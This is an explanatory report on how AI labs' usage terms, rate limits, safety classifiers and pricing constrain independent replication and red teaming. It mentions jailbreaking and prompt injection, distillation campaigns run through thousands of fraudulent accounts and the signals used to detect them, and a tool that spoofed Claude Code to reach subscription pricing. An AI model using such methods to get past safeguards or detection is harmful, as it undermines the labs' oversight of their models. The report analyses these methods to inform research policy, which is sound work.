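# How AI companies' limits on automated use affect independent safety research and replication

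## What outside researchers need in order to check a lab's claims

Labs, the companies that develop and sell access to leading AI models, restrict automated use of those models. They set limits in their contracts, cap the number of requests a customer may send, screen requests for forbidden content and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. These measures are meant to prevent misuse and share out scarce computing capacity, but they also restrict independent researchers, who test a model without being employed or commissioned by the lab that made it and without the lab controlling what they write. These researchers have to send a model thousands of requests by program to learn how often it succeeds or fails, because they can learn very little from a handful of typed questions.

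Suppose a lab announces that its new model solves 80% of the problems in a coding test, and a university group attempts a replication, repeating the test to see whether it gets the same result. The group needs the version of the model that the lab tested. It also needs the same or an equivalent harness (or scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance, and it needs the model's own answers, with none blocked or replaced by another model's. Finally, it needs to be free to publish what it finds, including results unfavorable to the lab.

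### Getting to the model

Outside researchers ordinarily get access to a lab's model in one of two ways. A subscription lets a person type questions into an app for a monthly fee. The API lets a program send the questions, and the company charges by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. Replications nearly always use the API because they can involve five hundred programming problems, too many to paste in by hand.

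Both routes require an account, which the lab can suspend. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives AI developers more control over who studies their systems than search engine owners have, because anyone can use a search engine without signing in. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the proposal, notes that researchers also depend on these accounts for other work, so the risk of losing one may be enough to put them off.

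### The same model, tested the same way

A model's name does not always identify the exact version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that incomplete version records for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, undermine any comparison between one run and the next. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the March and June 2023 versions of each model differed by as much as 60% in their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and run it again years later.

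Researchers still need to keep the copy of the model used in the original study. *CARE-MH* (2026) re-ran published tests of language models in mental health, and for some configurations its ratings differed from the originals by more than a point. These large shifts included models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights can be downloaded. According to the paper, the likely reason is that the versions now available behave differently from the ones in the first study. Scores also changed when the project replaced retired grading models with newer ones and kept the answers the same, so a replication also needs the original grader when one model grades another.

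The harness matters at least as much. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that runs tests independently of the labs, ranks it as the most important choice in setting up a test of AI agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. If a university group gets 70% where the lab got 80%, the lab may have exaggerated, or the group may have used a plainer harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also found that on some benchmarks, changing the harness while keeping the same models and tasks can substantially change which models appear to perform best.

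Evaluators using the same harness can still get different scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model with the same harness and tasks, varying only the computing resources available to the agent. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous settings. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless they know the set-ups matched. It also concedes that a lab can dedicate hardware to its tests, while outsiders can't easily do the same.

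That obstacle would remain even if every lab dropped the restrictions in its terms of service, and so would incomplete reporting. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. Those conditions can include which problems the lab left out. Epoch AI notes, for example, that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

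### Enough runs

A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its score from a single run of a test depends partly on luck. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the scores. Repeating the test multiplies the number of requests, and evaluators then run into rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time.

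Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives misuse and capacity as the two reasons for limiting customers' usage. The company limits requests per minute, tokens per minute and how quickly a customer's usage may increase. It also caps monthly spending, starting at $500 in the lowest standard tier. New customers may start below that tier until they have built up a history, which is awkward for a research group that opens an account to run one large test. Customers can ask for higher limits.

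Rate limits can distort a replication's result as well as slow it down. Epoch AI compared several companies that host the same open-weight models. When some hosts returned rate-limit errors, Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which substantially lowered those hosts' scores. Epoch counted the errors deliberately, to measure the hosts. It normally clears them before publishing a score, and a group that didn't would underestimate the model's ability.

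### The model's own answers

A classifier here is a separate automated system that screens requests or answers for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the classifiers on its Claude Fable models look for: offensive hacking techniques, a large part of biology, a narrow set of tasks in the development of AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model may answer in place of the one the user chose, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's apps do this by default and show a notice. API customers get a refusal unless they switch fallback on.

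If 25 of the coding test's 500 problems touch on computer security closely enough for a classifier to stop them, the group will have 25 missing answers with fallback off. Marking them wrong can lower the score by as much as five points, even though the model is no worse at programming. With fallback on, an older, weaker model answers those 25, so the score combines results from two models and doesn't accurately measure either. Long tasks make this worse because, under the system described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it that allow fallback can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One flagged step may therefore leave the weaker model to do the rest of the task.

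The API does label these events. Each response names the model that produced it, and a refusal normally carries a category. Anthropic explains in its billing guide that this category distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface had stopped an answer. That complaint is much weaker for blocks that a lab discloses in this way. Inspect, testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now lets an evaluator name the fallback models or use none. Even with these labels, the group still doesn't know whether the model would have solved the problem.

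### Freedom to publish

A group that gets 60% when the lab reported 80% has to consider whether the lab might suspend its account or sue, a risk it would not face if it had confirmed the lab's figure. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers fear suspension or legal reprisal for releasing findings as well as for running the tests.

Developers sometimes give outside assessors access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues found that such access is usually governed by individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A researcher may therefore have to choose between the access an ordinary customer has and greater access on the lab's conditions.

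Replication can still work, as when Epoch AI compared labs' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs for a selection of leading models and found no significant differences. GPQA is relatively easy to replicate because it is multiple-choice and needs no elaborate harness. With only 198 questions, the comparison could miss an inflation of two or three points, but it does rule out gross exaggeration for those models on that test.

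### Claims that need no access

Some claims can be checked without all five conditions, because the output itself is the evidence. In December 2026 Anthropic released a machine-checked proof, found by one of its internal models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders with no access to the model rebuilt the proof from public files and ran it through three separate checking programs. Outsiders can also check a proof written in ordinary prose, though with more room for error. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no machine-checked proofs, after a sign error came to light.

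A claim about a rate is different because it covers every attempt, including unpublished ones, and an outsider can test it only by making a great many new attempts. The 80% on the coding test is a claim of this kind, as is a claim that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with a weapon. One announcement can contain both kinds of claim. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from a model that the company had not yet released, each with a machine-checkable proof, and adds that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Anyone can check the theorems, but the proofs don't show whether the $2,000 figure is right or how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

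### Why safety testing looks like misuse

A lab's rules create different problems for replicating a coding score and for independent safety testing. Most programming problems are harmless, so researchers replicating a coding score mainly have to deal with model versions, test harnesses, rate limits and the occasional classifier that wrongly flags a request. Independent safety researchers often have no published score to reproduce. They look for harmful behaviour that the lab may not have found or reported, and much of this work is red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to expose its flaws. Red teaming requires them to make requests that the lab's usage policy, the list of forbidden uses in its terms of service, prohibits.

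When researchers test the whole product, a block by a classifier is a result, because the classifier is one of the safeguards being tested, whereas in a coding test it is only a nuisance. But if they want to know how the model would behave if someone got past the classifier, the block prevents them from finding out. Repeated blocks also use up the researcher's allowance, since Anthropic counts every refused request against the rate limit. The company also charges for early refusals in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

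Labs' suspicion of automated use is reasonable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says it could recognize the campaigns by their massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and focus on the content most valuable for training a model. A benchmark run can show all three signs, because it sends the same template repeatedly with only the problem changed and concentrates on one skill, often coding.

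Request volume alone is a poor way to tell abuse from research. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three. A 500-problem coding test, run ten times by an agent that makes thirty requests per problem, also takes 150,000 requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which is also routine in academic evaluations. Coordination across many accounts, shared payment methods and technical traces that led back to the companies were better evidence. An honest research group with one account in its own name shows none of these signs. But impostors know this, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters often exploited them.

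Safety testing involves a high volume of repetitive requests, including some about forbidden topics. It differs from misuse because the tester acts in good faith, wanting to find and fix flaws and designing the work to avoid harm. A classifier that processes one request at a time can't detect this difference, which depends on the tester's purpose and what happens to the answers afterwards.

Several kinds of evidence can help establish how much independent checking the labs' restrictions prevent, and whether a lab could relax them for genuine researchers without also relaxing them for people who pose as researchers. The contracts show what a lab may do to a researcher, but not how often labs do it. Calculations show which tests fit within the published limits and a university's budget. Independent benchmark runs show what outsiders have managed in practice, and detection experiments show whether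 outsiders would notice an unannounced change to a model. Enforcement records and misuse reports give some evidence of how much abuse there is and whom the rules catch. Researchers' reports of bans and warnings give some evidence about the tests people decided not to run, which logs don't record. There is also legal precedent, because people who study computer security and social media platforms had similar disputes with companies before AI researchers did.

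## What the terms of service and usage policies forbid

A university group that wants to test Claude, Anthropic's family of models, must agree to the company's *Commercial Terms of Service* if it uses the API, or to the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) if it uses the app. Both contracts incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which also covers customers who get access to Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google.

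Anthropic's lists of prohibited uses contain no general exemption for research, although the company can authorise some of what it forbids. A plain replication run through the API breaks none of the rules, but red teaming usually breaks them, and so does testing the app with a script.

These terms are not typical of the industry. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes Anthropic as among the more aggressive companies in restricting use, because the coders who use agents most have favoured its models and it has struggled to find enough computing capacity. OpenAI has been less restrictive about outside tools.

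| What Anthropic restricts | Applies to | Research it affects | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated access without an API key | App | Sending a benchmark to the app by script | Where Anthropic explicitly permits it |
| Scraping or harvesting data | App | Collecting thousands of the app's answers | Where the terms permit it |
| Getting round limits (no clause names rate limits, but general bans on bypassing restrictions probably apply) | App and API | Splitting a large run among several accounts | Prior authorization |
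| Bypassing safeguards, including by jailbreaking | App and API | Red teaming | Prior authorization |
| Building a competing product or model | App and API | Developing a model with Claude's help | Express approval, under the API contract |
| Training any AI model on Claude's answers | App and API | Training a small model to grade answers | Prior authorization |
| Access from unsupported regions | App and API | Working with a co-author abroad | None stated |
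| Multiple accounts used to evade detection, guardrails or a ban | App and API | Sharing access with a colleague whom Anthropic has banned | None stated |

### Automated access and collecting answers

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using the app through a bot or script without an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. This matters more to researchers studying the app itself than to a group with 500 coding problems, which would probably use the API anyway. The app and the API treat flagged requests differently by default, so API results may not describe what app users get. A researcher who suspects that the app sometimes gives dangerous advice to people in distress can measure how often by typing every question by hand or asking Anthropic for permission to use a script. Otherwise, she has to test the API and accept that her figure may not hold for the app.

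The consumer terms also forbid scraping. The API contract has no such clause among its use restrictions, and it gives customers ownership of the model's answers as long as they comply with the terms. It treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information, so the confidentiality clause doesn't stop the group from publishing its transcripts, which other people need to check the scoring. Red teamers are in a weaker position because Anthropic could dispute their ownership of any answers they got by breaking the rules.

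A catch-all clause in Anthropic's consumer terms could worry a cautious university lawyer, because it forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An unfavourable test result can harm a company's reputation, though the clause governs how people use the service and Anthropic may never have meant it for critics. Anthropic also asks users to report harmful or biased answers, so it would be odd to punish people for finding them. The API contract has no equivalent clause among its use restrictions, which is another reason for researchers to prefer it.

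### Training models and competing with Anthropic

Anthropic's API contract forbids using Claude to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Its usage policy also forbids using Claude's answers to train any AI model without Anthropic's prior authorization, even one that doesn't compete with Claude.

The ban on training models on Claude's answers without permission covers some ordinary research. A group with 50,000 answers may want to train a small model to tell refusals from compliance, because reading them all would take months. Another group may train a small open-weight model on Claude's answers to see whether bad habits pass from one model to the other. Both would need permission, even though neither would be building a rival to Claude. The ban doesn't apply to asking an existing model to grade the answers, because that involves no training.

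Anthropic doesn't define "competing" in the clause. Most independent researchers don't build anything Anthropic would plausibly see as a rival product, but some university departments train their own open-weight models and benchmark them against commercial ones. For those departments, the purpose of using Claude would matter. Comparing Claude with a finished model is hard to describe as building a competing model, but using Claude's answers to decide how to improve the department's model is closer to that.

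The API contract also forbids reverse engineering and helping anyone else break these restrictions. An experiment that infers a model's hidden structure from its answers could count as reverse engineering. Publishing a large collection of answers might help someone else train a rival model, but it would be hard to argue that the researcher supported an attempt she didn't know about.

Anthropic has used its competition rules against other labs. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that the company revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had been comparing its own models with Claude, including on safety, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic considered this a violation. If so, the rules can cover a common kind of safety comparison. But the Anthropic spokesperson quoted by VentureBeat talked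 about OpenAI's technical staff using Claude's coding tools, so it isn't clear that Anthropic would have revoked access for benchmarking alone.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly lost access to Claude in Cursor, a coding program. In a memo, xAI co-founder Tony Wu attributed the loss to a new Anthropic policy towards all its major competitors. OpenAI and xAI both sell rival models, so an independent researcher can't infer much about her own risk from either case.

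### Red teaming and security research

The clause that matters most to safety researchers forbids intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails without prior authorization. Anthropic's two examples are jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces something it would normally refuse, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads. Red teamers routinely do both, and the clause forbids this without permission even when they act in good faith.

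Anthropic exempts some security research, but the exemption is in the part of its policy about breaking into computer systems. Researchers may test systems that they own or operate, or that the owner has authorised them to test. They may also work within an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, or under a published vulnerability disclosure policy. A researcher can therefore use Claude to look for security flaws in her university's server if the university authorises it. But Claude belongs to Anthropic, and the exemption doesn't lift the separate ban on jailbreaking it, so the policy protects research on Claude's own weaknesses much less than research that uses Claude as a tool.

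Two less prominent rules affect other experiments. Anthropic forbids using Claude to bypass the guardrails or terms of other services. This would cover a researcher who has Claude write jailbreaks for a rival company's model, if that company prohibits them. Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Some safety tests put a model under prolonged pressure to see whether its behaviour changes. The word "needless" probably exempts an experiment with a clear purpose, but a researcher planning hundreds of hostile conversations might want to confirm that first.

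Anthropic says it may adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A public testing body could in principle benefit from this. The policy has no equivalent provision for independent researchers as a group, but they can ask for authorization and, in some fields, apply to specific access programmes.

### Limits, accounts and regions

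Anthropic's lists of prohibited conduct don't mention rate limits by name, but the consumer terms forbid bypassing the company's "systems or protective measures", and the usage policy forbids bypassing "restrictions". A group that opened five accounts to finish its run five times as fast would probably break the rule about restrictions. It is less clear whether the group would also break the rule about multiple accounts, because Anthropic aims that rule at people who coordinate malicious activity, avoid detection, get around guardrails or repeat forbidden requests. The group could avoid the question by asking Anthropic for a higher limit.

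Under Anthropic's clause on evading bans, one person's ban can affect a whole team. A banned person may not use another account, and nobody else may give them access. If Anthropic bans the doctoral student who does a group's red teaming, her supervisor can't let her continue under his account, even to run a harmless coding test.

App users must also give accurate account information and not share their accounts. This rules out a method used in social media studies, in which researchers create accounts for fictitious people to see whether a platform treats them differently.

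Anthropic forbids people from using Claude in unsupported regions or helping others do so. A researcher in London who sends prompts on behalf of a colleague in an unsupported country could be breaking this rule. Discussing the results with that colleague is different because it doesn't give the colleague access to the model. API customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and what they use Claude for. This is a small burden for an honest research group, and it lets the group explain an unusual pattern of requests.

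### The November 2026 revision and the penalties

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms and publishes machine-written summaries. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic previously reserved the right to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a customer's access, where throttling means slowing an account down. Under the current wording, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. Anthropic doesn't explain "limit", which could mean removing some models or features.

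Anthropic doesn't promise to warn anyone first. It can choose any of the five measures, even when it only suspects that a customer "may have violated" the policy. A warning would let a researcher stop, explain herself or apply for authorization before she lost an account that other projects depended on.

ConductAtlas lists as an addition to the policy the Cyber Verification Program, which lets users doing security research apply for adjusted safeguards. The policy also has a programme for the life sciences. Both exist because classifiers can block legitimate work. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, which should reassure a group whose coding benchmark includes some computer security problems. Researchers still need authorization to jailbreak Claude.

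API customers have somewhat better protection against suspension than app users. Anthropic may suspend API access if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the rules. It must then make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and, if the customer fixes the problem, to restore access. Under the consumer terms, it may suspend access at any time without notice, though users can appeal.

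Researchers have little recourse if Anthropic suspends their account by mistake. The company accepts no liability for data or anything else that an API customer loses through a suspension. The two sides must first try to settle a dispute informally, for up to 45 days, before either can go to binding arbitration. Either side can still seek equitable relief, such as a court order, but few research groups could afford to go to court over a suspended account. A group that loses access a week before a conference deadline will probably miss it.

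### The dispute over third-party harnesses

The most public argument about Anthropic's rules has been over how customers pay for automated use. For heavy users, a flat monthly subscription is much cheaper than the API. VentureBeat quotes a Hacker News user who estimated that a month of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, could easily consume more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. The Max subscription cost $200, though the gap varies with use. The Next Web (2026) later reported cost increases of up to 50 times for users who had to change how they paid.

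Some third-party harnesses let people use Claude at the subscription price without Anthropic's own software. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, signed in with a subscriber's OAuth token, a credential that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. It then sent information that caused Anthropic's servers to process its requests as if they came from Claude Code.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked tools that did this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't diagnose. Users tended to blame the model when a harness failed. The new safeguards also automatically banned some accounts, which Shihipar acknowledged was an error, and Anthropic began reversing the bans. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile", though another developer thought Anthropic had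 been gentle with people abusing their subscriptions. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that OpenCode worked with OpenAI and soon released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions.

In February, Anthropic added a statement to the Claude Code documentation that using a subscription's OAuth token in any other product or tool would violate the terms, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing. That claim had some basis, because the consumer terms of October 2025 already prohibited automated access without an API key unless the company permitted it. But subscribers whose outside tools had worked without trouble could easily have missed that prohibition.

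The same month, Google also restricted users of Antigravity, its coding product, who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs AI agents continuously. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others, according to Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026). He acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking Google's terms and promised them a way to regain access. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* suggests Google may also have had a commercial motive, since OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had just joined OpenAI.

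It is unclear how far Google's restrictions went. The OECD's machine-written summary, *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), lists some broader Google accounts among those affected, but Mohan's published comments concern Antigravity. The difference would matter to a researcher who also keeps her email and documents with Google.

In March, OpenCode removed its Claude subscription login after legal demands from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a chronology on a personal blog. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans' allowances in OpenClaw. In a customer email reproduced in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*, the company said it would extend the rule to all third-party harnesses.

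Customers could still run Claude in those harnesses, but they had to pay through the API or buy "extra usage" on top of their subscription, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way these tools are used and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. Steinberger accused the company of betraying open-source developers.

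Anthropic's argument about capacity is more convincing than its argument about bugs. An outside harness can have the same bugs whether the customer pays by subscription or by token, yet Anthropic allows it when the customer pays by token. Flat-rate pricing depends on most people using much less than they could. A person may send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, by Axios' estimate, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Anthropic therefore had good reason to charge separately for agents, even if its early explanations made the issue sound more technical than it was.

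In May Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses and for the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that the credit would range from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, and that subscribers who enabled further use would pay API rates for it. Many users reacted angrily, and some said they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

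The June credits did not take effect as planned. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). On 7 October it added a different benefit for Max, Ultra and Team subscribers, a monthly credit to spend on the API. They can still run the Agent SDK on their ordinary subscription allowance.

Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, toolmakers may not route requests through their users' subscriptions, and developers building products on Claude should use API keys. Subscribers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, including one that another company hosts. A researcher could therefore use her subscription for a small test in Claude Code, although Anthropic sets its advertised limits for "ordinary, individual usage". If the result she wants to check came from a different harness, she will normally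 need the API, which can make the replication considerably more expensive.

### What the written rules leave out

A subscriber could not have predicted these events from the contract. The consumer terms restricted automated access before January 2026, but OpenCode worked until Anthropic blocked it. When the company paused the credits in June, it told customers that third-party apps still drew on their subscription limits, although it had announced in April that this would stop. It may have meant apps such as Zed, which run Anthropic's own software instead of imitating it, but it didn't say so in the notice.

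The rules on red teaming leave similar uncertainty. Anthropic's terms allow it to tolerate unauthorised jailbreaking by academics, approve it privately or close their accounts. It could also ban someone by mistake for running a harmless benchmark, as it mistakenly banned some coders in January. The contracts don't show how many researchers ask for authorisation, how many get it, or what happens to those who go ahead without asking.

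## How rate limits, cost and harness rules limit a replication

Anthropic's terms allow a plain replication through the API. Whether a university group can complete a meaningful one depends on how many tasks it must run, how fast its account can send them, what they cost, and how closely its harness matches the lab's.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a model solves a proportion p of the n tasks in a test. If the tasks are independent of one another, the standard error of the score, which measures how far chance typically moves it from the model's true success rate, is:

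√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval to one point in each direction would take 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.01)² tasks, or about 6,150. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a higher rate limit would not provide enough distinct tasks to reach that precision.

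Running the same 500 tasks again helps less than running new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because the test contains these questions and not another, equally good set. Repeated attempts average out prediction noise but leave data noise as it was. With k attempts at each task, the standard error becomes:

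√((V + W/k)/n)

Here V is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. If a model always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time, its average success rate is 80%, V is 0.11 and W is 0.05. The interval is then ±3.5 percentage points with one attempt per task, ±3.0 with five, and would still be ±2.9 with unlimited attempts.

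That floor matters less if the group only wants to check the lab's figure than if it wants to know how good the model is at programming in general, because the lab used the same 500 tasks and the choice of tasks affects both scores alike. If the lab and the group each ran this imaginary model once, their scores would usually fall within 2.8 points of each other. With five runs each, the scores would usually fall within 1.2 points, so the group could usually detect a two-point exaggeration if the two tests were otherwise the same.

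Real agents can be noisier than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

### A worked example

A coding test with 500 tasks, five attempts at each task and a million tokens per attempt would use 2.5 billion tokens. This illustrative workload is on the heavy side. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used about the same total on 21,730 attempts at a range of agent tasks, an average of roughly 115,000 tokens each.

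An account that can process 2 million tokens a minute finishes the example in about 21 hours, while one limited to 50,000 takes about 35 days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens, the text sent to the model, and $50 per million output tokens, the text it produces. If 90% of the tokens are input, the group pays $35,000 before any discount, with $22,500 for input and $12,500 for output.

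A 21-hour wait hardly matters, but a 35-day wait can prevent the replication from finishing, because the model may not stay available that long. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 days after launching it, so a 35-day run that began on launch day would have stopped near the start.

A low rate limit can also lower the score by causing timeouts. Many tests stop an attempt after a fixed time so that a stuck agent doesn't run forever. At 50,000 tokens a minute, a million-token attempt takes 20 minutes if nothing else is running on the account, and an hour if three such attempts run at once. With a 40-minute time limit, all three would time out, and the group would record three failures that don't reflect the model's ability. The group could avoid this by running one attempt at a time or by not counting time spent waiting for the API.

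### Where real accounts fall

The 35-day case was realistic until recently. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that in September 2025 OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. At the old limit, the example would have taken 58 days.

The table below applies the standard limits that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by December 2026. The example now costs $28,000 on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It costs $35,000 on GPT-6 Astra, whose prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* match those of Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic limits input and output tokens separately, and input takes longer in this example. OpenAI sets a single token limit.

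| Model and account tier | Tokens a minute | Time at full speed | Monthly spending cap | Months needed under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Start | 500,000 (input) | 75 hours | $500 | 56 |
| Fable 5.2, Build | 1.5 million (input) | 25 hours | $1,000 | 28 |
| Fable 5.2, Scale | 4 million (input) | 9 hours | $200,000 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 1 million | 42 hours | $500 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 4 million | 10 hours | $5,000 | 7 |
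| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 40 million | 1 hour | $200,000 | 1 |

In the lower tiers, the spending cap stops the run long before the token limit would. The token limit would let a group in Anthropic's Start tier send the whole job in about three days. But at full speed, the group would reach its $500 monthly cap in about 80 minutes and then have to wait until the next month or ask for a higher limit.

A group with enough money can usually get past the caps. OpenAI automatically moves a customer to its top tier after $500 in total purchases. Anthropic promotes accounts according to their usage history and standing. The token limits then matter little, but limits on sudden jumps in traffic can still slow a run. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million tokens a minute to increase their rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which would stretch the one-hour run to about three hours.

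Google makes new customers wait longer. To reach the top tier of the Gemini API, a customer must have paid $1,000 in total and made the first payment at least 30 days earlier, so a group that opens an account when a model comes out can't reach that tier for a month. Until then, the group can spend at most $2,000 a month. Even in the top tier, Google may also limit spending to $200 in any ten minutes, so a $35,000 job would take about 29 hours.

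### What a run costs in practice

A careful group would pay less than the list price for an agent test by caching its input. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread this text from a cache, and doesn't count it towards the rate limit. Storing new text in a short-lived cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. If 90% of the input in the worked example came from the cache, the bill would fall from $28,000 to about $12,700.

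Anthropic and OpenAI also halve their prices for requests that customers submit in batches, with the results collected later. Batching works poorly for agents, because an agent needs each answer before it can take its next step, but it works well for question-and-answer tests. Running GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions eight times, with the model writing 10,000 tokens per answer, would cost about $630 on Fable 5.2 at full price and about half that in batches, which fits within Anthropic's lowest standard cap.

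Actual bills vary just as widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, though a single run of one of them, GAIA, cost as much as $2,829. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that running Fable 5 on all the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $9,940, twice as much as running Claude Opus 4.8. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 in total. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected that run alone to cost about $20,000.

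Prices have fallen since September 2025, when the worked example would have cost $52,500 on Opus 4.1 at the prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded. It costs $14,000 on Opus 5.5 today. But a lab's most prominent claims usually concern its newest model, which is often its most expensive, and a group that waits for a cheaper model may be checking a claim that few people still care about. Anthropic says academic discounts may be available, and some labs give researchers free credits.

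### How much the harness changes a score

Endor Labs, a security vendor, tested Fable 5 twice on the same 200 tasks, which involve fixing vulnerabilities in real software projects. In Claude Code, 59.8% of the patches worked, and 19.0% both worked and passed hidden security tests (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 72.6% and 29% for the same model in Cursor. The Cursor result topped Endor's leaderboard, while the Claude Code result had been in the middle.

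One task shows how a harness can have this effect. In Claude Code, the model first wrote a secure version of a file in LangChain, a library for building AI applications. The harness rejected the edit because the model hadn't read the file. When the model wrote the file again, it left out one of the security checks. The model kept that check when it ran in Cursor.

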